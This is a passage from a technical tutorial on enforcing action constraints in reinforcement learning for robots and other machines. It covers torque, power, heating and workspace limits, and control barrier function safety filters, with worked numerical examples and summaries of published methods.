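Here the mass matrix $H$ describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its current posture, and $C$ collects gravity and the forces caused by the arm's own motion. Both depend only on the state, so the torque is linear in $x$ apart from a constant. For a single joint with an inertia of 2 kg·m², a speed of 1 rad/s, a gravity load of 30 N·m and a time step of 0.1 s, the formula becomes $\tau = 200x + 10$. A torque limit of 60 N·m in either direction then means $-0.35 \le x \le 0.25$. Compared with the constant-speed movement of $x = 0.1$, the joint can reduce $x$ by up to 0.45 rad but increase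 it by only 0.15 rad, because countering gravity already uses half of the torque available in the positive direction.

In an arm with several joints, accelerating the shoulder also loads the elbow. The mass matrix describes this coupling, which turns the box of allowed torques into a slanted polytope of allowed accelerations.

*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) uses a physics simulator to check torques instead of writing this polytope down. The simulator runs each proposed movement, followed by braking to a stop, and computes the torques. If every torque is within its limit and nothing collides, the robot executes the movement. Otherwise, it follows the braking trajectory from the previous step. The method handled systems with up to four arms and more than 30 joints, and it can include contact forces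 that a simple formula omits. But the check gives only a pass or a fail, so a movement that exceeds a limit by 1% is rejected in the same way as one that exceeds it by 50%.

### Mechanical power

The mechanical power of a joint is its torque times its speed. A battery or power supply limits the total over all joints, which Kasaura and colleagues write in their benchmark as

$$\sum_i w_i a_i \le P.$$

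They set $P$ to 0.3, 1 and 3 for a two-joint arm and to 20 for a six-joint running robot, in the simulators' scaled units. The constraint is linear because the state fixes the speeds $w_i$, which act as the weights. As the joints speed up or slow down, the boundary of the feasible set tilts and shifts.

Suppose two joints turn at speeds $w = (4, -2)$ rad/s, their torques must lie between −1 and 1 N·m, and the supply delivers at most 3 W. The policy outputs the torques (1, 0.2). The first joint uses $4 \times 1 = 4$ W. The second joint's torque opposes its motion, so it brakes and contributes $-2 \times 0.2 = -0.4$ W. The net power is 3.6 W, 0.6 W over the limit. The nearest action that meets the limit is (0.88, 0.26), with a net power of $3.52 - 0.52 = 3$ W. It reduces the first joint's torque and brakes the second joint a little harder.

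This correction works only if the energy from the braking joint can feed the driving one. In many machines it can't, and the braking energy turns into heat. The benchmark's second power limit covers that case by counting only the joints that use power:

$$\sum_i \max(w_i a_i, 0) \le P.$$

By this measure the proposal (1, 0.2) draws 4 W, and the corrected action (0.88, 0.26) still draws 3.52 W. The nearest feasible action is now (0.75, 0.2), which leaves the braking joint's command unchanged. A real supply may recover part of the braking energy. If it recovers half, the proposal draws $4 - 0.2 = 3.8$ W. The limit remains convex in this case.

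The feasible set has flat sides even though the function $\max(w_i a_i, 0)$ has a kink. The sum of $\max(w_i a_i, 0)$ over all joints is at most $P$ exactly when the sum of $w_i a_i$ over each nonempty group of joints is at most $P$. This gives three linear constraints for two joints and 63 for six. A designer can reduce the 63 to 13 by adding a variable $t_i$ for each joint, with $t_i \ge 0$, $t_i \ge w_i a_i$ and $\sum_i t_i \le P$.

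Neither power limit protects a joint that isn't moving. When $w_i = 0$, the joint's power is zero at any torque, even if its motor is pushing at full strength against a wall and getting hot.

### Effort and heating

A motor's windings heat up roughly with the square of its torque, so a cap on heating has the form $\sum_i k_i a_i^2 \le E$ with positive weights $k_i$. The feasible torques form an ellipsoid, or a disc when there are two joints with equal weights. The benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues includes the disc $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 0.05$, and also a version in which the weights depend on posture:

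$$\sum_i a_i^2 \sin^2\theta_i \le 0.1.$$

If only one joint is active, its torque may reach 0.32 at an angle of 90° and 0.63 at 30°. At 0° the term vanishes and only the box from −1 to 1 applies. The benchmark gives no physical interpretation of the formula. It caps squared effort, and a given torque counts more toward the cap in some postures than in others. It would be wrong as a model of heating, because a given torque heats the motor by about the same amount at any joint angle. It is mainly useful for testing whether an algorithm can handle an ellipsoid that changes shape from step to step.

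Temperature itself is difficult to control by limiting individual actions, because heat builds up over minutes while the policy acts many times per second. A cap low enough to be safe for an hour of walking would also rule out a short jump with cold motors. A designer could lower $E$ as the measured temperature rises, but recent work on walking robots mostly handles heat through training.

*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave the policy the motor temperatures and added rewards for keeping them within limits. With this policy, a four-legged Unitree A1 carrying 3 kg walked for over 27 minutes, whereas the ordinary policy triggered overheat protection within about 7. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used one policy for walking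 and trained a second to correct it according to the robot's thermal state. With both policies, an A1 carrying the same load walked over several kinds of terrain for more than 13 minutes, compared with about 5 with the first policy alone.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, address the difference in time scales by predicting the temperature at which each motor would settle if the current gait continued. They base the predictions on average squared torques and joint speeds, and reward the policy for lowering the highest one. The predictions respond within one gait cycle, so the policy can learn from them without observing a temperature. None of these rewards forbids an individual action, and the hard limit is the overheat protection, which stops the robot.

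### Workspace limits and a trained robot arm

A wall limits where parts of a robot arm may go, but the policy commands joint movements. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that converts a small joint movement $x$ into the movement of a point on the arm. If $n$ is the unit vector pointing towards a flat wall and $d$ is the point's remaining distance from it, the constraint is $n^\top J x \le d$. This constraint is linear in $x$, but it is only accurate for small movements, so the designer needs to leave some clearance.

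Pham and colleagues combined several of these limits on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. They enforced 36 joint constraints (a lower and an upper bound on position, speed and torque for each joint) and 20 collision constraints. A collision constraint becomes active when an object comes within a set distance, and caps the speed at which the gap may close:

$$\dot d \ge -\xi\,\frac{d-d_m}{d_M-d_m}.$$

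Here $d_M$ is the distance at which the constraint becomes active, $d_m$ is the smallest distance allowed, and $\xi$ is the highest closing speed allowed at $d_M$. With $\xi = 0.4$ m/s, $d_m = 0.1$ m and $d_M = 0.5$ m, the distance may shrink at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.3 m, and must not shrink when it is 0.1 m. The researchers read the joint limits automatically from a standard robot description file, but had to build the collision shapes by hand.

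The arm's task was to reach a target without touching an obstacle. Trained without constraints for 7,000 simulated episodes, it learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions. When every action was corrected to the nearest feasible one, it never collided, and the correction added about 4 ms to each step. Learning speed depended heavily on which actions the algorithm learned from. The unconstrained version needed 5,350 episodes to reach an average reward of 700, and a version that learned only from its proposed actions needed 4,950. A version that learned from both the corrected actions and the proposed ones, with a penalty for proposals that violated the constraints, needed 3,250. A version that learned only from the corrected actions never reached that reward.

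On the physical arm, the unconstrained policy knocked over a balloon, while the constrained policy reached around it. The team then trained a simplified version of the task from scratch on the real robot for six hours, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never hit it. This is good evidence that hard constraints can make training on a real machine practical, though it comes from one arm and one stationary obstacle at a known position.

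### Limits on legged robots

The legged robot built for low gravity needs different limits for different tasks. Its designers capped torque at 10 N·m for walking and 12 N·m for turning in flight, and left the motors' full torque available for jumping. For in-flight turning, they also limited joint speed by restricting torque. Once a joint exceeds a set speed, the constraint permits only torques that slow it down, which halves the box by keeping that joint's torque on one side of zero. They applied the torque and braking limits in simulation, but enforced the joint-angle limits both in simulation and on the robot, where a safety filter checks them.

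Tao and colleagues split the limits similarly, enforcing the motor's torque limit at every simulated step but putting joint power and joint position limits into the reward as penalties. Across these recent robots, the limits that apply to every action are mostly bounds on individual motors or joints, which take little computation to apply and are easy to check against a data sheet. Limits on total power are standard in benchmarks for action constraints, but researchers handled power and heat through the reward for these robots.

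### Allocation and building energy

A fixed amount of any resource leads to the same inequalities. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assign ambulances to base stations and shared bicycles to docking stations. If $a_k$ is the number of vehicles at station $k$ and $C$ the size of the fleet, then

$$\sum_k a_k = C, \qquad C_k^{\min} \le a_k \le C_k^{\max},$$

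with further bounds on the totals for each region of the city. All of these are linear. Because the fleet total is an equation, almost any random change to an action breaks it, and the researchers explore by adding noise to the network's weights instead. They also treat the allocation as fractions of the fleet and round to whole vehicles at the end. The rounding needs care: three equal shares of 100 bicycles round to 33 each, and one bicycle disappears. Size is a further difficulty, since their problems have 95 dimensions and the method of Pham and colleagues, with its six, did not scale that far.

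In a building, heaters that share an electrical connection must keep their total power below its capacity. Keeping a room above a minimum temperature for comfort adds a limit that depends on the state. If a room at 20 °C would lose 0.5 °C over the next interval and each kilowatt of heating adds 0.4 °C, keeping it at 20 °C or above requires at least 1.25 kW. The calculation is similar for a joint near its position limit. PROF, a 2021 method that Kasaura and colleagues cite, enforces convex constraints in energy management.

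### When the written limit is wrong

Any limit that depends on the state is calculated from a measurement, which may be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the first joint in the power example has sped up from 4 to 4.4 rad/s by the time its torque of 0.75 N·m takes effect. It then draws 3.3 W, 10% above the limit. If the designer knows that the joint can't exceed 4.4 rad/s before the next measurement, calculating the permitted torque from that speed lowers it to 0.68 N·m and guarantees that the joint stays within its power limit.

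Kiemel and Kröger point out that a robot has to collect sensor data before it can decide, and that this delay takes up a larger share of each step when the robot acts more often. A delay of 4 ms is 8% of a step at 20 decisions per second and nearly the whole step at 240. The formula also has to match the decision rate. They tested a standard trajectory library that assumes continuous control. It kept the joint within its limits at 300 decisions per second but let it exceed the position and velocity limits at 10. At 4, the library restricted the motion so much that the joint reached neither limit.

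Designers usually protect against such errors with a margin. In their later paper, Kiemel and Kröger suggest subtracting a margin from the manufacturer's torque limits to compensate for simulator errors. Each margin removes some safe actions, and several together can leave a robot too weak for its task. With a single torque cap of 10 N·m, the low-gravity robot could walk but not jump at full strength. Limits that are too tight can also conflict and leave no feasible action. But a small feasible set doesn't always lower performance. The disc $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 0.05$ covers about 4% of the torque box, and in the benchmark the best algorithms scored about as well with it as without it.

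Some constraints are convex, yet the software rejects them. Kasaura and colleagues could not use one common package, cvxpylayers, for four of their constraints, because it accepts only formulas built according to particular rules. One of the four, with $q$ standing for the sum of the two torques $a_1$ and $a_2$, was

$$a_1^2 + q^2 + 2\,q\,a_1\cos\theta_2 \le 0.05.$$

The set is convex at every angle, but the term with the cosine is not a convex function on its own, so software that checks the formula piece by piece cannot confirm that the whole is convex. The left-hand side is also the squared length of the vector

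$$\big(a_1 + q\cos\theta_2,\;\; q\sin\theta_2\big),$$

whose entries are linear in the action. A cap on the length of such a vector is a standard convex constraint, and rewriting the limit in this way should make it acceptable. No rewriting helps when the set itself is not convex, as with a motor that must either stay off or run at no less than a tenth of full power. The designer then has to choose one convex piece of the set at each step, or use a method that doesn't need convexity.

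## Deriving action limits from a safety requirement with control barrier functions

Whether a velocity is safe for the round robot depends on its distance from the obstacle. Full speed to the right is harmless when the obstacle is 10 m away, but causes a collision within a tenth of a second when the gap is 5 cm. A control barrier function therefore limits velocity more tightly as the gap closes.

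### The safe set

The designer starts with a function $h$ of the state, and the safe set contains every state with $h(x) \ge 0$. From here on, $x$ stands for the state and $u$ for the action, as in control engineering. For the robot, the state is the position of its centre, and

$$h(x) = \lVert x - (2,0) \rVert - 1,$$

which is the gap between the two bodies. It equals 1 at the starting point and 0 on contact.

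A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the standard introduction to the method, define safety in exactly this way. Whether the set is forward invariant depends on how the state moves, which the method assumes has the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

The dot means the rate of change over time, $f$ is the motion without any action, and $g$ converts the action into motion. For a pendulum, gravity belongs in $f$, and the motor's torque acts through $g$. The robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity and stands still without a command, so $f = 0$ and $\dot x = u$.

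### The barrier condition

By the chain rule, $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big),$$

where the gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ grows fastest. Forbidding any decrease in $h$ would certainly keep the system safe, and some early methods amounted to this. But the robot could then never move closer to the obstacle, even from 10 m away. At the other extreme is a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: under mild conditions, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ at every point where $h = 0$. A limit that applies only there would let the robot drive at full speed until contact and then require it to stop instantly.

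The control barrier function condition lies between the two:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The designer chooses the constant $\alpha > 0$, which is unrelated to the step size in the Lagrangian methods. The margin $h$ may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so it may not shrink at all at the boundary, where $h = 0$.

To see why this keeps the system safe, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

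$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \ge 0.$$

As long as the actions satisfy $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, the product $e^{\alpha t} h(t)$ never decreases, so $h(t) \ge e^{-\alpha t} h(0)$. A system that starts with $h \ge 0$ therefore keeps $h \ge 0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a positive margin $h$ takes at least $\ln 2 / 0.5 \approx 1.39$ seconds to halve, and at least as long for each further halving.

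A function $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. The robot meets this requirement easily, because standing still gives $\dot h = 0$, which is enough wherever $h \ge 0$, but heavier or faster machines may not meet it. The general definition also allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero in place of $\alpha h$. This freedom keeps the condition from being needlessly strict. Ames and colleagues note that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, and the gradient of $h$ is non-zero on the set's boundary, then $h$ satisfies the condition on that set for some choice of this function.

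The condition also moves the system back toward the safe set if something pushes it out. When $h$ is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so $h$ has to grow. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulate an object that should stay at least 3 m from the origin, with a wall at 1 m and $\alpha = 3$ per second. Released at 2 m, the object receives a command to move away from the wall at 3 m/s, and it approaches the 3 m line exponentially. This recovery is useful only if the designer leaves some space between the edge of the safe set and the actual hazard. The round robot has no such space, so a negative $h$ means that it has already collided.

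### Why the limit is linear

The condition is easier to recognise with the action on the left:

$$-\nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\,u \;\le\; \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) + \alpha h(x).$$

At each moment the state is fixed, so $u$ is the only unknown, and the condition is a single linear constraint, one row of $Ax \le b$ with $u$ in place of $x$. The permitted actions therefore form a half-space, whatever the shape of the safe set. In the obstacle example, the permitted velocities at each position form a convex set even though the set of safe positions is not convex.

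The collision constraint on the industrial arm in the previous section is a barrier condition. The example numbers there correspond to $h = d - 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second, where $d$ is the distance to the object in metres.

### Correcting the proposed action

A safety filter uses the condition to correct the policy's proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$ as little as possible. Writing $a = g(x)^\top \nabla h(x)$ and $b = -\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) - \alpha h(x)$, the filter solves the quadratic program

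$$\min_u \tfrac12 \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad a^\top u \ge b.$$

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied programs of this type to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. With several constraints, the filter needs a solver. With only one, the answer is a formula:

$$u_{\text{exec}} = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{\max\big(0,\; b - a^\top u_{\text{prop}}\big)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\; a.$$

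Only movement along $a$ changes $a^\top u$, so the shortest correction moves $u$ along $a$ just until the condition holds. A proposed action that already satisfies the condition stays unchanged. Yang and colleagues use this formula to avoid running a solver at every step in each of 4,096 parallel simulations.

### The robot and the obstacle

At the starting point (0,0), the gap is $h = 1$. Moving left increases it fastest, so $\nabla h = (-1, 0)$, and with $\dot x = u = (v_x, v_y)$ the gap changes at the rate $\dot h = -v_x$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the barrier condition becomes

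$$-v_x \ge -0.5 \times 1, \quad\text{so}\quad v_x \le 0.5.$$

Suppose the policy proposes (1.0, 0.2). Then $a^\top u_{\text{prop}} = -1$ and $b = -0.5$, so the proposal falls short of the constraint by 0.5. The correction is $0.5 \times (-1, 0)$, and the robot executes (0.5, 0.2). The filter halves the speed towards the obstacle and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The corrected velocity lies within the box from −1 to 1, so adding the box to the quadratic program would not change the result.

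If the robot holds this velocity for 0.1 s, it reaches (0.05, 0.02), where the gap is

$$\sqrt{1.95^2 + 0.02^2} - 1 \approx 0.9501.$$

When a command is held over a step $\Delta t$, $h$ must keep at least a share $1 - \alpha\Delta t$ of its value, here 0.95, and the robot stays just above this limit. A filter that corrected the velocity continuously would keep $h$ above $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.9512$. In the next step the gradient has turned slightly, so the filter changes the same proposed velocity to about (0.477, 0.205), which slows the robot a little more and begins to push it sideways.

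The limit is more visibly slanted when the robot is not directly in front of the obstacle. At (0.8, 1.6) the gap is again 1 m, but the gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and the condition reads

$$-0.6\,v_x + 0.8\,v_y \ge -0.5.$$

The filter leaves the proposal (1.0, 0.2) unchanged there. The proposal (1.0, −0.5) would close the gap at 1 m/s, twice the permitted rate, so the filter changes it to (0.7, −0.1). A designer who wants to preserve the forward speed can give changes in some components more weight. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for that case. If squared changes in $v_x$ count four times as much as those in $v_y$, the corrected velocity is about (0.90, 0.05).

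Safety does not ensure that the robot reaches its goal. If the goal is at (4,0) and the policy always proposes (1, 0), the robot creeps towards (1,0) and effectively stops there, because the filter removes forward speed without ever adding sideways speed. Chen and colleagues describe such unwanted resting points, endless loops and paths that run off to infinity as known side effects of barrier filters. For a system of this type moving around an obstacle, they consider a single unstable resting point the best possible result. The robot's resting point is unstable in this sense, since constantly proposing (1.0, 0.2) takes it around the obstacle. A learning agent can discover this route if its reward favours reaching the goal and it explores sideways movements.

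### What α changes

The inequality keeps the robot safe for every positive $\alpha$, and the value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. The table shows the robot driving straight at the obstacle as fast as the filter allows, up to the robot's top speed of 1 m/s.

| α (per second) | Highest speed at a gap of 1 m | Gap at which the filter starts to slow the robot | Time to go from a gap of 1 m to 0.1 m |
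|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 m/s | 10 m | 23 s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 2 m | 4.6 s |
| 1 | 1 m/s | 1 m | 2.3 s |
| 5 | 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.9 s |

A small $\alpha$ makes the robot slow down while it is still far from obstacles, so in a cluttered room it would rarely reach full speed. A large $\alpha$ lets the policy act without interference until the robot is closer to the obstacle, but then requires sharper braking. At $\alpha = 5$, the robot has to slow from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s in about 0.14 s, which is possible for a simulated point but may not be for a heavy robot. Large values also depend more on accurate sensors and short time steps, because the robot has less space to correct an error.

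### Several barriers at once

Each additional hazard gets its own barrier function, which adds a linear constraint, so the permitted actions form a polytope once the velocity limits are included. Suppose a wall keeps the robot's centre below $y = 0.3$ m, where $y$ is the centre's second coordinate. With $h_2 = 0.3 - y$ and the same $\alpha$, the robot at the starting point must also keep $v_y \le 0.15$. The proposed velocity (1.0, 0.2) then becomes (0.5, 0.15).

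Ames and colleagues describe a two-legged robot, DURUS, that has to land each foot on a narrow stepping stone. This requirement applies only at the end of a step, whereas a barrier function has to stay non-negative throughout. They therefore draw two circles that intersect the ground at the two edges of the stone, and require the swinging foot to stay inside the larger circle and outside the smaller one, so that it can only come down on the stone. In simulation, both barrier functions stayed non-negative as the robot crossed stones with different spacing.

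Yang and colleagues instead combine all obstacles and walls into one barrier function, equal to the smallest of the individual gaps. This leaves one constraint, so the closed formula still applies, but the filter then reacts only to the nearest hazard. In the example with the wall, it would lower $v_y$ to 0.15 and let the robot drive towards the obstacle at full speed until the obstacle was closer than the wall. The gradient also jumps where two gaps are equal, and the basic theory does not cover such jumps. Enforcing every constraint separately avoids both problems but requires a solver.

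### When the command is a force

Most machines cannot set their velocity directly. Their motors produce forces, which change the velocity over time. If $h$ depends only on position, the action then drops out of the barrier condition. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show this for a car that follows another at a safe distance and chooses its acceleration. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition is

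$$v_{\text{lead}} - v + (\text{gap} - \delta) \ge 0,$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest distance allowed. If the lead car drives at 20 m/s, the follower at 25 m/s, and the gap exceeds $\delta$ by 3 m, the left-hand side is −2. No acceleration can fix this, because none changes the current speed instantly.

The number of times the designer has to differentiate $h$ before the action appears is called the relative degree. It is 1 for the velocity-controlled robot and 2 for the car. For a relative degree of 2, the remedy is to treat the first condition as a second barrier function,

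$$h_2 = \dot h + \alpha_1 h,$$

and to require $\dot h_2 \ge -\alpha_2 h_2$. Written out, this is

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\, h \ge 0,$$

which contains the acceleration and is still linear in the action. The argument for safety now has two stages. The new condition keeps $h_2 \ge 0$, which means that $\dot h \ge -\alpha_1 h$, and this in turn keeps $h \ge 0$. A designer can repeat the step for higher relative degrees.

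The second stage works only if $h_2$ is non-negative at the start, so the protected set is smaller than the safe set. Suppose the round robot commanded its acceleration, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$. When it moves straight towards the obstacle at speed $v$, $h_2 \ge 0$ means $v \le 0.5h$, so the earlier limit on the command is now a limit on the state. A robot that is 1 m from the obstacle and already moving at 1 m/s violates this limit. The filter then requires braking at 0.75 m/s², but allows gentler braking as the robot slows. If the robot brakes no harder than required, it hits the obstacle after two seconds at 0.18 m/s.

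With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the same starting state would be inside the protected set, and the filter would initially require 1 m/s² instead. Xiao and Belta note that a large enough $\alpha_1$ always exists if $h$ is positive at the start, but that no value works if $h$ is zero and falling. The existence of such an $\alpha_1$ does not guarantee that the motors can brake that hard. In case the object crosses the first boundary, Moon and colleagues add a failsafe boundary beyond it. Their constraint works like a spring that stiffens as the object moves from the first boundary towards the second.

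A designer can also include the speed in $h$ from the start, so that the force appears in its first derivative. Ames and colleagues use $h = D - \tau v$ for cruise control, where $D$ is the distance to the car ahead and $\tau$ is a minimum time gap. With $\tau = 2$ s, a car travelling at 25 m/s must stay at least 50 m behind.

Another construction starts from an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h(x)$ as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the system performed the manoeuvre from state $x$ onwards. For a robot that can brake at 0.5 m/s² and heads straight for an obstacle at distance $d$, the margin is $h = d - v^2$, with $d$ in metres and $v$ in metres per second. At 1 m and 1 m/s the margin is zero, so the robot can just stop in time if it brakes immediately. The construction accounts for the limited braking force, but the filter also needs the gradient of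 $h$, which takes a lot of computation when the system has many state variables.

### Combining the filter with deep reinforcement learning

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, describe their algorithm, RL-CBF, as the first to integrate barrier-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning. They wanted the agent to stay safe from the first episode, even when the designer's model of the machine is poor. They split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part $d(s)$:

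$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t).$$

A Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a prediction and its uncertainty, estimates $d(s)$ from recorded transitions. The filter enforces the step-by-step form of the barrier condition, $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$, using a pessimistic value of $d$, for example two standard deviations from the prediction for 95% confidence. In the round robot's example, $\eta$ would be 0.05. If the predicted drift towards the obstacle were 0.05 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the filter would have to allow for a drift of 0.15 m/s, which would lower the robot's limit from 0.5 to 0.35 m/s. The limit rises again as more data reduce the uncertainty.

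The quadratic program stays simple because the barrier functions are linear in the state, which gives the safe set flat sides, and because the Gaussian process trains on only the latest batch of about 1,000 data points. The program also includes a slack variable that allows violations of the condition at a very large penalty. If no available action satisfies the condition, the filter still returns one that keeps the system as close to the safe set as possible. The guarantee then covers a larger set than the one the designer specified.

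RL-CBF also addresses the policy's dependence on the filter by including corrections from earlier rounds of training in the next proposal. A second network learns these corrections, and its output is added to the policy's output. The quadratic program then adds a fresh correction to this sum to produce the executed action. The fresh correction provides the safety guarantee, so errors in the second network affect only how well the agent learns.

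Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In the first, a motor had to balance a pendulum and keep it within 1 radian of upright. The known model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. The TRPO and DDPG versions of RL-CBF never left the safe region during training, whereas both algorithms violated the limit severely without the filter. Early in training, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe region, but by the end the policy's actions no longer needed correction.

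On the second task, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from its neighbours. Its model left out drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. Agents with the filter never violated the safety requirement, while those without it collided in almost all trials, even late in training. The filtered DDPG agent stayed safe throughout even though it never learned to drive well.

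Cheng and colleagues plot the largest angle and the smallest gap in each episode instead of counting violations, so their results can distinguish no violations from many but don't allow a more precise comparison. Both tasks have few state variables, and the designer could write down a safe set by hand. They acknowledge that assuming such a set is available is a significant assumption, since it is difficult in general to compute a set that the system can stay inside.

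### Learning the limit from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had already shown that a filter can work without equations of motion. They assume that the machine measures a safety signal $c$, such as a temperature or the negative of a distance, which must stay below a bound $C$. A small neural network learns how sensitive the signal is to the action:

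$$c(s_{t+1}) \approx c(s_t) + w(s_t)^\top a_t.$$

The network takes the state and returns the vector $w$. Because the model is linear in the action, requiring $c(s_{t+1}) \le C$ gives a linear constraint, and the same closed formula as before gives the nearest permitted action. The result, called a safety layer, is attached to the end of the policy network.

Before reinforcement learning began, the model trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and one hidden layer of ten neurons was enough. With less varied data, from episodes that each repeated a single random action, the model predicted the signal better but corrected actions worse.

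The four tasks were to move a ball towards a changing target in one and three dimensions, and to steer a spaceship down a corridor and across a diamond-shaped arena. With the safety layer, DDPG had no violations in any of ten runs on any task. The researchers also tried penalties for approaching the walls, with six distances, but a significant share of episodes always ended in a violation. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting a wall before they earned any reward.

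The count of zero violations comes from an evaluation episode after each training episode, although the researchers also state that no violations occurred during training. It excludes the random episodes used to fit the model, which ended whenever the agent broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues suggest that a real plant could collect such data within a conservative limit, with a backup controller taking over when the agent reaches it.

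The learned model provides weaker protection than a valid barrier function. It predicts only one step ahead and allows the agent to use up the whole remaining margin in that step, which corresponds to $\eta = 1$ in the condition used by Cheng and colleagues. For the round robot with steps of 0.1 s, it would permit full speed until the gap fell below 0.1 m. The model also predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero, which is wrong for a spaceship that coasts towards a wall with its engines off. To compensate, the researchers add a safety margin, so in the 1-unit-wide corridor the layer starts to correct actions 0.05 units from the wall.

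The closed formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. Near both the obstacle and the wall from the earlier example, the layer would apply only the larger correction and return (0.5, 0.2), which breaks the wall's limit of 0.15. The researchers observed no problems near corners in their own tasks, and note that a solver could handle several constraints at once. Their method's main advantage is that it needs only a log of past operation, whereas the barrier filter of Cheng and colleagues needs at least a rough model and a suitable $h$.

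### Reachability and predictive filters

Two other methods derive feasible sets from a safety requirement by looking further ahead. Reachability analysis works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable, and forbids actions that lead to them. This gives the largest possible safe set, but the usual computation covers the state space with a grid. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A predictive safety filter instead plans a short sequence of actions at each step, and permits a proposed action only if a plan that begins with it ends in a region already known to be safe. The check in the previous section that an arm could still brake to a stop is a simple case. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines this idea with barrier functions. Its method trains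 a backup policy to return the system quickly to a small region that has been proved safe, simulates that policy forward from the current state, and derives linear constraints that keep this escape available. The backup policy itself does not have to be proved safe, because a state counts as safe only if the simulated return succeeds. In the paper's simulations, which assume exactly known dynamics, the method kept a vehicle in its lane and a quadrotor with ten state variables within its limits in every test, and scored higher than all the methods it was compared with.

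## When a barrier filter's guarantee fails

A barrier filter keeps $h$ non-negative only if the machine can carry out the action the barrier condition requires, the filter corrects the action at every instant, and the equations of motion are right. Real machines meet none of these conditions exactly, because motors have limits, computers act in steps and models contain errors. Even a filter that keeps $h$ non-negative can leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle.

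### Limited brakes

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 3 m/s, is 1 m away from it, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2 \times 2) = 2.25$ m. Even with full braking it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. If the designer sets $h$ equal to the distance $d$, then $h = 1$ and this doomed state counts as safe. The emergency-manoeuvre construction from the previous section, with full braking as the manoeuvre, subtracts the stopping distance:

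$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4},$$

which is $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$. At a distance of 1 m, this function reaches zero at 2 m/s.

The two-stage condition for machines that command a force does not solve the problem, because it contains no limit on the force. With $h = d$ and $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 6$ per second, it requires no braking at a distance of 1 m and a speed of 3 m/s. If the robot could follow it exactly, the required braking would pass the 2 m/s² limit after 0.02 s and peak at 6.6 m/s² after 0.17 s. Once the required braking exceeds the limit, no permitted action satisfies the condition, so the feasible set is empty.

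The corrected function avoids this. If the robot brakes at a rate $b$, then $\dot h = -v + vb/2$. Full braking makes this zero, which satisfies the barrier condition wherever $h \ge 0$. At least one action is therefore always feasible, as long as the robot starts with $h \ge 0$ and the brakes deliver 2 m/s². If a wet floor limits braking to 1.5 m/s², a robot that relies on the same formula when it is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s hits the wall at 1 m/s.

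### Slack variables

When the feasible set is empty, the quadratic program has no solution, and the robot does whatever the programmer arranged for that case. Designers usually prevent this with a slack variable $\varepsilon \ge 0$, an amount by which the action may miss the condition at a high price:

$$\min_{u,\,\varepsilon}\; \tfrac12\lVert u - u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + \ell\,\varepsilon^2 \quad\text{with}\quad a^\top u + \varepsilon \ge b.$$

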